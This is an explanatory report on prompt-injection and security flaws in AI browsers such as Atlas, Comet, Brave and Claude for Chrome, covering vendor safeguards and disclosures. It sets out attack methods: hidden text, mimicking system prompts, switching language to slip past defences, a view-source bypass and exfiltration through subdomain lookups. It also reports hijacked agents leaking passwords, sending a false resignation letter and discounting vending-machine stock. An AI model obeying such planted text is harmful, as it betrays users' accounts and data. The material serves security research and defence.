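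Brave uses a second AI model, an "alignment checker", to check whether the agent's proposed response matches what the user wanted. The checker receives Brave's instructions, the user's request and the proposed response, but not the page itself, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Brave acknowledges that an attacker could still reach the checker by getting the agent to include an attack in its response. According to Google's *Chrome Security*, Chrome has a similar checker and also tries to limit the agent to sites relevant to the task. In its announcement, Brave doesn't say how often its checker misses an attack.

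If the checker flags an action, the browser warns the user and asks for permission. Brave decided against asking at every new site because people who see frequent warnings learn to ignore them, so if the checker misses an attack, the user may never see a request. According to release notes copied on the MalwareTips forum, Brave also later fixed a flaw that could let a compromised chat panel approve the assistant's permission requests without the user doing anything.

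The strongest protection is to confine the agent to a separate browser profile that has its own cookies and logins and starts out signed in to no accounts. In the October attacks, an agent in such a profile would have found no Perplexity, Gmail or Opera account to read, even if it had followed the attacker's instructions. The profile wouldn't have prevented the Tabstack leak, because in that case the agent gave away the conversation itself.

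A University of Washington team studied seven AI browsers and found that those giving their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky of the seven, but it also had the fewest capabilities.

Brave's agent has the same trade-off. When Chaikin and Sahib introduced the project in August 2025, they gave the example of asking an assistant to book a flight to London. The examples on Brave's help page are mostly tasks that don't need an account, such as comparing prices, checking facts and finding discount codes. Users can sign in to accounts inside the agent's profile, but the profile keeps its data after they close the window. Someone who signs in to Gmail there for one task could give the agent access to the inbox during the next, unless they sign out or clear the profile first.

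## ChatGPT Atlas: reports from its first week and OpenAI's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, the same day Brave published its attacks on Comet and Fellou. Within a week, outsiders had reported several ways to mislead Atlas or tamper with the user's ChatGPT account, including a malformed web address that Atlas treated as a prompt. OpenAI had said at launch that some attacks would succeed. Over the next nine months, it built automated attackers to find attacks its own testers had missed.

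### Safeguards at launch

Some of Atlas's safeguards restricted what the agent could do. According to OpenAI, it could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes a help page saying that the agent also could not access saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT's memory. These limits would have hindered two of Guardio's attacks on Comet, since one ended in a download and the other used card details saved in the browser.

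Other safeguards relied more on the user or the model. In logged-out mode, the agent worked without the user's cookies, so a hijacked agent would find no open accounts, much as in the separate profile Brave later built. On sensitive sites such as banks, Watch Mode paused the agent if the user switched away from the tab. OpenAI had also trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) mentions a setting for controlling the agent's logins site by site and quotes a warning in agent mode that attackers might still get at users' data or act as them on logged-in sites.

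The next day OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave a fuller account on X, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added systems to detect attacks and respond quickly to new ones. He recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need an account, and logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites".

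That advice is sensible but hard to apply, because even on a trusted site such as Reddit or Gmail, the agent reads text written by strangers. Willison liked logged-out mode and thought OpenAI was well placed to spot new attacks, because it can watch for them across all its users. But he objected to leaving security decisions to users, and argued that a defence that works 99% of the time fails in practice because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

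Willison also tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a bank's site, but it didn't seem to start on either, and the agent kept working after Willison switched to another program. GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites. The failure on the bank's site is harder to explain, because OpenAI had given financial institutions as its example of sensitive sites. One person's test of two sites is too small to establish how often Watch Mode failed, but it does show that users could not rely on it.

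### Test results from an earlier agent

The launch post contained no test results. It referred readers to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published in July for the agent that Atlas's agent mode grew out of. That agent worked in a remote browser. The published results therefore didn't cover the change that mattered most for security, which was moving the agent into the user's own browser, alongside their existing logins.

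OpenAI tested how often the model resisted injections. For three of the four tests, it also gave scores for two versions of the earlier product, Operator, one built on GPT-4o and one on o3. Those scores were not especially reassuring either.

| What the model had to resist | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, in a text-only browser | 99.5% | – | – |
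| Irrelevant instructions, in a visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation, in a visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it, in a visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent failed a third of the cases in the last row, which are the closest to Brave's attacks on Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon. It did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both kinds of data theft, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the differences could be noise. The high score in the first row comes from artificial examples that OpenAI generated.

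A failure rate of 33% doesn't mean that a third of real attacks would have worked, because OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios found in red-teaming, which makes them harder than a random sample of attacks. OpenAI also tested the model alone, without the product's monitors and confirmation requests.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked the user for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. But OpenAI ran those tests to see whether the agent would make mistakes, and it describes no test in which a web page contained an instruction not to ask. An attacker can easily add such an instruction. Brave's text for the Fellou attack included one, as Willison's *8 posts tagged “browser-agents”* shows. If asking is a learned behavior, an injection that takes control of the model may stop it from asking.

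Several cybersecurity organisations had also run test attacks on the agent for OpenAI before July, focusing on data theft. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders could not tell which attacks the testers had tried. On launch day, outsiders began trying their own.

### A replaced summary and an overwritten clipboard

The first report came from a researcher using the name P1njc70r, who put instructions in barely legible grey text in a Google Docs document and asked ChatGPT to analyze the page. ChatGPT produced the phrase "Trust No AI" instead of a summary. According to Tangermann, The Register repeated the attack successfully.

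*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes another attack. A web page can put text on a computer's clipboard when someone clicks a button, which is how "Copy link" buttons work. A user built a page whose buttons did this covertly. When Atlas's agent clicked one during a task, the page replaced the clipboard's contents with a malicious link. Anyone who later pasted the link into the address bar could land on a phishing page that collected their password and login code.

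The clipboard attack didn't require the agent to obey any text on the page, though Nolan groups it with prompt injection. The agent only had to click a button. A person who clicked the same button would have had the same result, but would have known about the click. Ordinary code would help against this attack, but training the model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't. The separate clipboard that OpenAI gave the agent on 28 October should have stopped the attack however the page was written.

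Neither demonstration took anyone's data. To steal an email through Atlas, an attacker would need the model to follow the planted text, open an inbox the user was logged in to, and send the contents somewhere without OpenAI's monitors or the user intervening. The Google Docs test showed only that the model could follow planted text. The clipboard test showed that a page could put a phishing link on the user's clipboard, but the user still had to paste the link, open it and type in a password.

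Changing an agent's answer can be enough to harm a user who relies on it. Stuckey's statement gives the example of an attacker who biases the agent's opinion while it shops. But press coverage quickly went from describing a silly phrase in Atlas's output to warning of emptied bank accounts, which the first week's tests didn't support. The security researcher Johann Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's controls made exploitation harder, but that a carefully written page could still make Atlas use its tools or display an attacker's text. Better evidence of data theft came later, from Wang and colleagues' tests of Atlas on imitation websites.

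### Tainted Memories

On 27 October LayerX reported a flaw it named Tainted Memories. ChatGPT's memory keeps notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects, from one conversation to the next. LayerX found that a web page could add its own note to this memory using an old technique called cross-site request forgery.

1. The user logs in to ChatGPT, and the browser stores a cookie.
2. The user clicks a link to a page the attacker controls.
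3. The page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the cookie automatically, so ChatGPT's servers treat the request as the user's.
4. The request plants the attacker's instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The user sees nothing.
5. The next time the user asks ChatGPT for something, the planted note becomes part of the model's input, and the model may follow it.

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this attack, because it lets a page send requests to other sites. A site can usually prevent it by checking that each request came from its own form. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it's unclear why ChatGPT accepted the forged request, or whether the request wrote to the memory directly or started a conversation in which the model saved the note.

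Most of the attacks on AI browsers ended when the user closed the page, but a planted memory is tied to the user's account and carries over to other browsers and computers. Someone who opens a malicious link at home could get altered answers at work. According to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), the memory stays until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it. OpenAI's rule that Atlas's agent could not read or write memories didn't prevent the attack, because the page wrote the memory and an ordinary chat read it, without involving the agent.

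This vulnerability affected ChatGPT users in every browser, although LayerX presented it as the first found in Atlas. LayerX's argument that Atlas users were in special danger is weak. It pointed out that they are logged in to ChatGPT by default, but regular ChatGPT users who stay signed in on other browsers face the same risk. It also cited Atlas's poor score at blocking known phishing pages, which matters only if someone has already reported the attacker's page.

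The company also described the result as remote code execution, which normally means an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine, but its demonstration showed something weaker. A user asked ChatGPT to write a script, and because of the planted memory, ChatGPT included a line that would fetch more code from the attacker's server. The user would still have to run the script. Programmers often run code from ChatGPT without reading every line, so the danger is real, but users who don't ask ChatGPT for code would not be exposed to it.

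LayerX's head of security research, Michelle Levy, told The Hacker News that such prompts could lead to data theft and other harm "without tripping meaningful safeguards". LayerX was more cautious in its own report, which describes ChatGPT blocking some attempts and adding a mild warning to others. The demonstration script also came with a warning, though LayerX thought it was easy to miss. The report does not include the number of attempts.

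LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI but gives no date, and neither its report nor the coverage in The Hacker News includes a reply from OpenAI or mentions a fix. OpenAI may have fixed it without an announcement, since a missing check on incoming requests is a common flaw with a well-known fix, and OpenAI would have had good reason to apply it. Atlas's later withdrawal doesn't show that the flaw is gone, because it was in ChatGPT's accounts, which still exist.

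OpenAI did act on LayerX's next report, sent on 30 October, which described an attack named BioShocking. In this attack, a web page presents a puzzle that rewards wrong answers. As SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* explains, the agent learns from the game that incorrect actions are acceptable, then treats handing out the user's credentials as acceptable too. LayerX lists the responses of six makers, and OpenAI's is the only one marked "Fixed".

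### OpenAI's automated attacker

On 22 December 2025 OpenAI described a different way of finding flaws, using a language model it had trained to attack Atlas's agent. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The attacker model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the injection on a page and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.

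OpenAI chose this method because serious attacks take many steps. To make a bank transfer, for example, an agent has to get many steps right before the attacker gains anything, and reinforcement learning can learn from a reward that arrives only at the end. OpenAI writes that most earlier automated testing had found simple failures, such as making a model print a certain phrase. The Google Docs demonstration also did this. The new attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

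In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask before sending an email, and the same post advises users to read such requests carefully. OpenAI doesn't explain what happened to the request in this case. The simulated user may have approved it, or the injection may have kept the agent from asking. The second would be more serious, because it would mean the confirmation scores from July don't apply when the agent is under attack.

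OpenAI also reports that, two months after launch, the attacker had found successful kinds of attack that had not appeared in red-teaming by OpenAI's staff and hired testers or in outside reports. This admission is against OpenAI's interest, though it doesn't describe the attacks or say how many kinds there were. The company trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks, gave it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

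The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. Guardio later succeeded in using Comet's own objections to refine a phishing page, which suggests that this advantage is large.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, argues in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that automated attacks catch obvious failures but leave the underlying problem unchanged. He says the problem is that nobody has clearly limited what these agents may do or whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI partly agrees, since it expects never to solve prompt injection completely. They disagree over whether making attacks rarer is enough to justify giving the product to ordinary users.

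### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI published a much larger version of the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for a commercial model's reinforcement learning.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. In each round, the training software picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email or one region of a web page. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Other software rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting it and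 finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

The researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a few tricks. Early in training, its attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender would treat the attacker's plan as a conclusion it had already reached. Trail of Bits had similarly fooled Comet with fake user requests and system instructions.

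OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human testers had attacked AI agents. None of these scenarios had been part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Practice accounts for some of that gap. GPT-5.5, without the special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on GPT-5.1 first, and GPT-Red did better still. The result therefore reflects the value of repeated attempts as much as the attacker's skill, though real attackers can practise too.

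The competition also set the location and goal of each attack in advance. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try, and the disclosures of 2025 support this. In HashJack, the malformed address and Tainted Memories, the researchers discovered the route by which the attacker's text got in. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to write attack text for a location that someone else has already identified.

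However, GPT-Red can carry an attack over from a simulation to a live system. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and wrote that new safeguards were being tested.

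### How well GPT-5.6 resists injection

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results depend a great deal on the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| The human testers' attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

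The 0.05% figure is the least relevant to browsing because it covers direct injections, in which someone uses the chat itself to try to override the instructions of the company that built the product. A browsing agent's main risk is text from outside the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the results OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's system card show the same difference, with failure rates low for direct attacks and higher for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

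The human testers' attacks are also an easy test because they are a fixed list written against older models. The figure of under 4% is more impressive because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, and the model had none of the extra safeguards that OpenAI puts around it in a product. For that reason, Wallace and colleagues think the test overstates what real attackers would achieve. Even so, at 4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts if the attempts were independent.

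For the last row, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some kinds of task from the training. On the worst of these sets, nearly half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. Grading errors, which keep any model from a perfect score, explain a little of this. The researchers call robustness "far from solved".

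Two gaps in the work matter especially for browsers. Some of GPT-Red's training imitated Atlas, with an agent that works from screenshots and an attacker who controls an advertisement or a comment on the page. But Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images and attacks that take several turns. The results also cover only planted instructions, not fraud, and some agents using GPT-5.6 Luna still fell for fraud in *ScamWorld*.

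### After Atlas

OpenAI announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026, six days after it had planned to announce the end of Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to a decision to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic, not to security. The risks remain, because OpenAI moved the browsing agent into its ChatGPT desktop app and offers an extension for Chrome.

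In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". It also tested the model in realistic browsing environments. The agent can also do more now. OpenAI lists downloads and support for logging in to accounts among the improvements in the desktop app, but at Atlas's launch it had counted the agent's inability to download files as a safeguard.

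## Comet's connected accounts and built-in extensions: reports from late 2025

Between September and November 2025, three security companies told Perplexity about attacks on Comet that began in a Google document, a calendar invitation and the browser's built-in extensions. ActiveFence and Zenity had to get Comet's model to follow a stranger's instructions. SquareX didn't need the model, because the weakness it reported was in the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands.

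### A false upgrade notice from a Google document

ActiveFence's researchers began by hiding instructions in invisible text on their own web page. Comet blocked their first attempts, but the instructions began to work after the researchers reached the query limit for free accounts. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) lists several possible reasons, including a switch to a smaller model, but the researchers couldn't see which model was answering.

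Comet had been telling free users to upgrade if they wanted more requests than the limit allowed, so the researchers also made it display a similar notice with a link to a fake Perplexity payment page.

Few people would ask for a summary of an unknown web page, so the researchers moved the instructions into a Google document. White text worked, but a reader could find it by highlighting the page. They then put the instructions in the alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud, of a tiny image hidden behind the document's text. When the user asked Comet to summarise the document, the upgrade notice appeared in the assistant's panel. The user still had to click the link and enter card details, but the notice concerned a real limit and appeared where Perplexity's own notices did.

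With the first version in Google Docs, Comet refused to summarise the document until a researcher added "please" to the request. ActiveFence says a revised version worked consistently without "please", but gives no counts. Sadek (2025) adds, in a copy of the report under the company's new name (Alice), that the attacks did not work on Pro accounts, whose users can choose the model.

ActiveFence reported its finding to Perplexity's bug bounty programme on 16 September, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" on 25 September. ActiveFence published on 6 October. Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the report as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity. ActiveFence took its post down on 11 October to give Perplexity time to fix the flaw and republished it on 15 October without reporting a confirmed fix.

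Neither company explains why Perplexity first rejected the report. The attack would have failed if Perplexity's reviewer tried it from a Pro account. But Perplexity had also rejected Cato's and LayerX's reports. It reversed all three decisions in October, after LayerX and ActiveFence had gone public, and the publicity probably prompted it to look again.

The new label was more useful than the old one because it identified a fault in the assistant's panel. The panel rendered a stranger's text as Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text and links, which produced a working link. Perplexity could change how the panel displays links without first making the model immune to hidden instructions.

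### From a calendar invitation to local files

In *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs describes its attack, which began with an invitation to a job interview. The event description contained a plausible agenda and real-looking names, followed by many blank lines and then the attacker's instructions. A person would have had to scroll down to see the instructions, but Comet read the whole description.

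The user asked Comet to accept the meeting, which required the agent to read an event the sender had written. In the hidden part of the event, the sender told the agent that the usual "Yes" button was broken and that accepting the invitation meant following instructions on another website. Visiting that site therefore looked like part of the user's task. Zenity calls this "intent collision", meaning that the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan.

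To make the instructions look familiar to the model, the researchers imitated the way Comet labels buttons for its agent and copied the format of reminders in Comet's own standing instructions, which they had extracted. They wrote the website in Hebrew because they had found that another language made it easier to get past Comet's defences. The site presented the rest of the job as a treasure hunt. A button there led to the folders on the user's computer, where the agent searched for a particular file containing dummy credentials, opened it and added its contents to a web address on the researchers' server.

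Comet could reach the folders because any browser can display them when someone enters an address beginning with "file://". In an ordinary browser, the user decides whether to open such an address. Comet let its agent open them too, and relied on the model to judge whether the user's task required it. If the model misunderstood the task, no other part of the browser stopped it. Comet warned the user in one version of the attack, but only after the data had been taken, and gave no warning in another version that ran in the background.

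The attack requires the user to ask Comet to handle the invitation, so Zenity's label "zero-click" is misleading. But people commonly give assistants this kind of task, and the user didn't have to approve anything afterwards.

The researchers tested the attack with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked with many different requests. They give no success rate. They note that this testing generates a lot of activity, so a company watching its own servers might notice an attacker preparing.

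Perplexity took 114 days to close the flaw:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the flaw |
| 21 November | Bugcrowd raises the report to P1, its highest priority |
| 4 December | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix |
| 27 January | Zenity finds a way round it |
| 11 February | Perplexity issues a second fix |
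| 13 February | Zenity confirms that the attack no longer works |

Zenity (2026) made the attack public on 3 March, together with a related one on a password manager.

Perplexity's first fix was ordinary code that stopped the agent from opening any "file://" address, whatever the model decided. Zenity bypassed it by putting "view-source:", a browser command for displaying a page's code, in front of the address. Perplexity had made a mistake programmers have made for decades, blocking one dangerous form of address instead of allowing only ordinary web addresses. According to Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, the repaired code checks for both forms, so it still relies on a list of forbidden addresses. Even so, a browser understands only a limited number of address types, so they are easier to block than malicious instructions, which an attacker can reword endlessly.

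### The password vault

In September 2025, 1Password became a security partner for Comet and released a version of its extension for the browser. It promised that "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features". On 3 November, Zenity reported to 1Password and Perplexity, Comet's developer, that a calendar invitation could make Comet's agent reveal those credentials.

Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires a password and a long Secret Key. Zenity's second report, *PerplexedBrowser*, explains that the agent needed neither because an unlocked 1Password extension signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. The agent searched the vault for a login, revealed the password and sent it out in a web address.

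The researchers then had the agent change the password of the 1Password account itself. The agent copied the Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after such a change and sent everything to their server. Multi-factor authentication would have kept an attacker from signing in with these details, but would not have stopped the agent from reading out individual passwords.

1Password decided on 24 November that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, argue that the agent did only what a signed-in user could do and didn't bypass any of the product's controls. They add that the extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command for exporting a whole vault. Those limits help against the first attack, but an attacker who has taken over the account doesn't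 need an export command.

Hall and Sen are right that 1Password's code worked as intended. But automatic sign-in is safe only when whoever is using the unlocked browser is its owner, and 1Password had released the extension for a browser in which that wasn't always true.

On 30 January 2026, 1Password added an option to turn off automatic sign-in. Two weeks later, Perplexity said it had improved its detection of such injections and made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. It also let users block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity considers the site block the strongest measure, because blocking the agent from 1Password would have prevented the whole attack. When Zenity published, however, users had to add the site themselves, and automatic sign-in was still on by default. Anyone who hadn't changed either setting relied on Perplexity's detector and on the agent asking for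 confirmation.

### A way to run programs through Comet's extensions

Comet's assistant panel is a web page that the browser loads from perplexity.ai. When the model on Perplexity's servers sends a command to click or type something, the page passes it to an extension built into Comet, which carries it out. Comet hides its built-in extensions from the list where users can normally switch extensions off.

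On 19 November 2025, SquareX, a browser security company, reported that these extensions could also start programs on the user's computer. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* traces this to an interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The interface started tools that run on the user's computer, and SquareX found that it would run any command. SquareX notes in *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025) that other browsers let an extension contact a local program only after someone has registered that program with the computer and the user has agreed.

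An ordinary malicious website couldn't use the interface, because the extensions took messages only from pages on perplexity.ai. An attacker would first have had to do one of the following:

- find a flaw that let them run a script on a perplexity.ai page
- intercept and alter the connection between the user and Perplexity
- break into Perplexity's systems, or get help from an employee
- replace one of the built-in extensions on the user's computer

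SquareX demonstrated the last of these. It turned on Comet's developer mode and installed an extension with the same ID as Comet's analytics extension. The installed extension injected a script into a perplexity.ai page, and the script used Comet's other built-in extension to run the WannaCry ransomware.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Dwyer objected that a human had installed the malware by hand, and said that users set up local tools themselves, specify the exact command and confirm any further commands. In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity added that the scenario would require an employee with access to its live systems to replace a legitimate extension with a malicious one.

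SquareX's Nishant Sharma replied in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that SquareX had chosen this demonstration because it didn't involve breaking into Perplexity, and that the danger was the interface's power, however an attacker reached it. The researchers had not set up a local tool or seen a request for consent. SquareX also said three outside researchers had repeated the attack.

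The companies disagree about the disclosure as well. SquareX says it reported the flaw on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received only a link to a Google document it couldn't open, asked for access and got no reply. After SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update, and later told Help Net Security it did so out of an "abundance of caution".

Perplexity had a fair point about the demonstration. Someone who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and install malicious software may not need Comet's help to do damage. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another browser security company, told Security Buzz that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" (*Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*).

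Perplexity's answer about consent is less convincing. The consent prompt may have appeared only on the screen where users add a tool. If so, a script that called the underlying interface directly would have bypassed it. Neither company confirms this, but it would explain why Perplexity described a consent step that SquareX never saw.

The claim that an attacker would need a Perplexity employee was wrong, and Perplexity had reason to know it. In August, the security company Hacktron had found a flaw on a perplexity.ai subdomain that let an attacker run a script there when a user clicked a link. Hacktron AI's *Securing Perplexity's AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) explains that Comet's extension accepted commands from every perplexity.ai subdomain. Using the flaw, the researchers read a Gmail inbox and changed a user's Perplexity username. They also found a command that would return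 the contents of local files. Perplexity patched the flaw within a day and paid them $6,000.

Three months before SquareX's report, Hacktron found the kind of flaw SquareX said an attacker would need, on Perplexity's own site. Nobody has shown that an attacker could have combined it with what SquareX found. Hacktron tried and failed to run programs on the computer, but it doesn't mention trying the MCP interface, which Comet may not have had yet. Perplexity's agent could still open local files in October, when Zenity reported the invitation attack, despite whatever Perplexity had changed in August.

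### Model failures and conventional flaws

One way to separate these cases is by whether the attack would have worked against a model that never mistook a stranger's text for the user's.

| Attack | Would it work against a perfect model? | What ordinary code could restrict |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence's upgrade notice | No | Links in the assistant's panel |
| Zenity's theft of local files | No | The agent's access to files |
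| Zenity's theft of passwords | No | Automatic sign-in and the agent's access to the vault |
| SquareX's ransomware | Yes | Who can start programs, and which ones |
| Hacktron's control of the extension | Yes | The scripting flaw and the trust in every subdomain |

The last two are conventional software flaws, as was the forged request behind Tainted Memories in ChatGPT. A reviewer who knew nothing about language models could have found them by listing which pages can send commands to the extension and what each command does. Hacktron's researchers began similarly, by reading the extension's settings file. They saw that it trusted every subdomain and looked for a weak one.

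Other companies have made similar mistakes. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that an ordinary Chrome extension with basic permissions could insert a script into the browser's Gemini panel. The script could turn on the camera and microphone and read local files. Unit 42 told Google in October 2025, and Google fixed the flaw in early January. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source AI browsers and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome. All nine were vulnerable to an attacker who had already exploited a memory bug to take control of the process displaying a web page. One of the two causes was that the software didn't check whether a prompt had come from the user.

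The first three attacks in the table are harder to classify. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, said of the company's findings: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". That explains well why the model obeyed the invitation, but not why the agent could open files. Perplexity removed that ability with a few lines of code, though the model may still be as easy to mislead. Before launch, security reviewers could have asked whether an agent for browsing the web needed access to local files, even if they hadn't thought of the invitation attack.

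Trail of Bits, which had audited Comet in April 2025, later made this argument about AI browsers in general. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) covers attacks on several products, which it doesn't name because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. It sorts the attacks by four movements of data:

1. Untrusted content enters the agent's conversation.
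2. Private data from the user's accounts enters the conversation.
3. Something in the conversation changes the user's state on a website, for instance by logging them in.
4. Data in the conversation leaves for the outside world.

The first movement alone can only mislead the user. For example, the researchers got an assistant to say falsely that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. By adding the third, they got an agent to silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. The first, second and fourth together resulted in theft, as in both of Zenity's attacks. The model's weakness explains the first movement, but the software determines whether the other three can follow.

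Blocking unfamiliar websites did not reliably prevent data theft. Where a browser allowed requests to Wikipedia, for example, the researchers had the agent open a nonexistent Wikipedia subdomain with the stolen data as its name. The computer had to look up that name, so anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read the data.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the conversation. With no sites on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one, it could contact only that site, and with more than one, it could send no requests. Ordinary code would enforce this, so an attacker couldn't get around it by manipulating the agent.

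Under this rule, Comet would still have read Zenity's invitation but could not have left the calendar's website. The rule would not have stopped ActiveFence's notice, because Comet only displayed a link. It also would not stop theft within one site. Trail of Bits took contact names and message snippets from an Instagram account by sending its owner a malicious message, and notes that the agent could have sent this data back through Instagram's chat.

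The rule would make agents much less useful to users. Taken literally, it would stop an agent that had read one shop's prices from visiting a second shop. Trail of Bits lists the rule among ideas that need more research.

AI browsers would need such a boundary even without Comet's particular mistakes. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the University of Washington study of seven AI browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) stole data across sites in Atlas and found that Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for the same attack. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. That response treats the missing boundary as harmless until someone finds an injection that works, although OpenAI itself expects people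 to keep finding them.

For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser with no access to the user's logins, much as Brave does with its separate profile. If someone signed in to a calendar there, the agent could still receive Zenity's invitation and might obey it, but the agent would not find an unlocked password vault. Local files need no login, so the browser would have to block access to them separately.

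## Claude for Chrome: a limited release with published failure rates

OpenAI launched Atlas without publishing test results for the browser itself. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released a competing extension, Claude for Chrome, and said that 11.2% of the attacks in its own tests still worked. It gave the extension to only 1,000 subscribers at first. Over the next year, Anthropic opened it to all paying customers, renamed it Claude in Chrome and published several more sets of results. The failure rates mostly fell, but one model's rate rose more than tenfold when Anthropic changed the attacks.

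### The August 2025 tests

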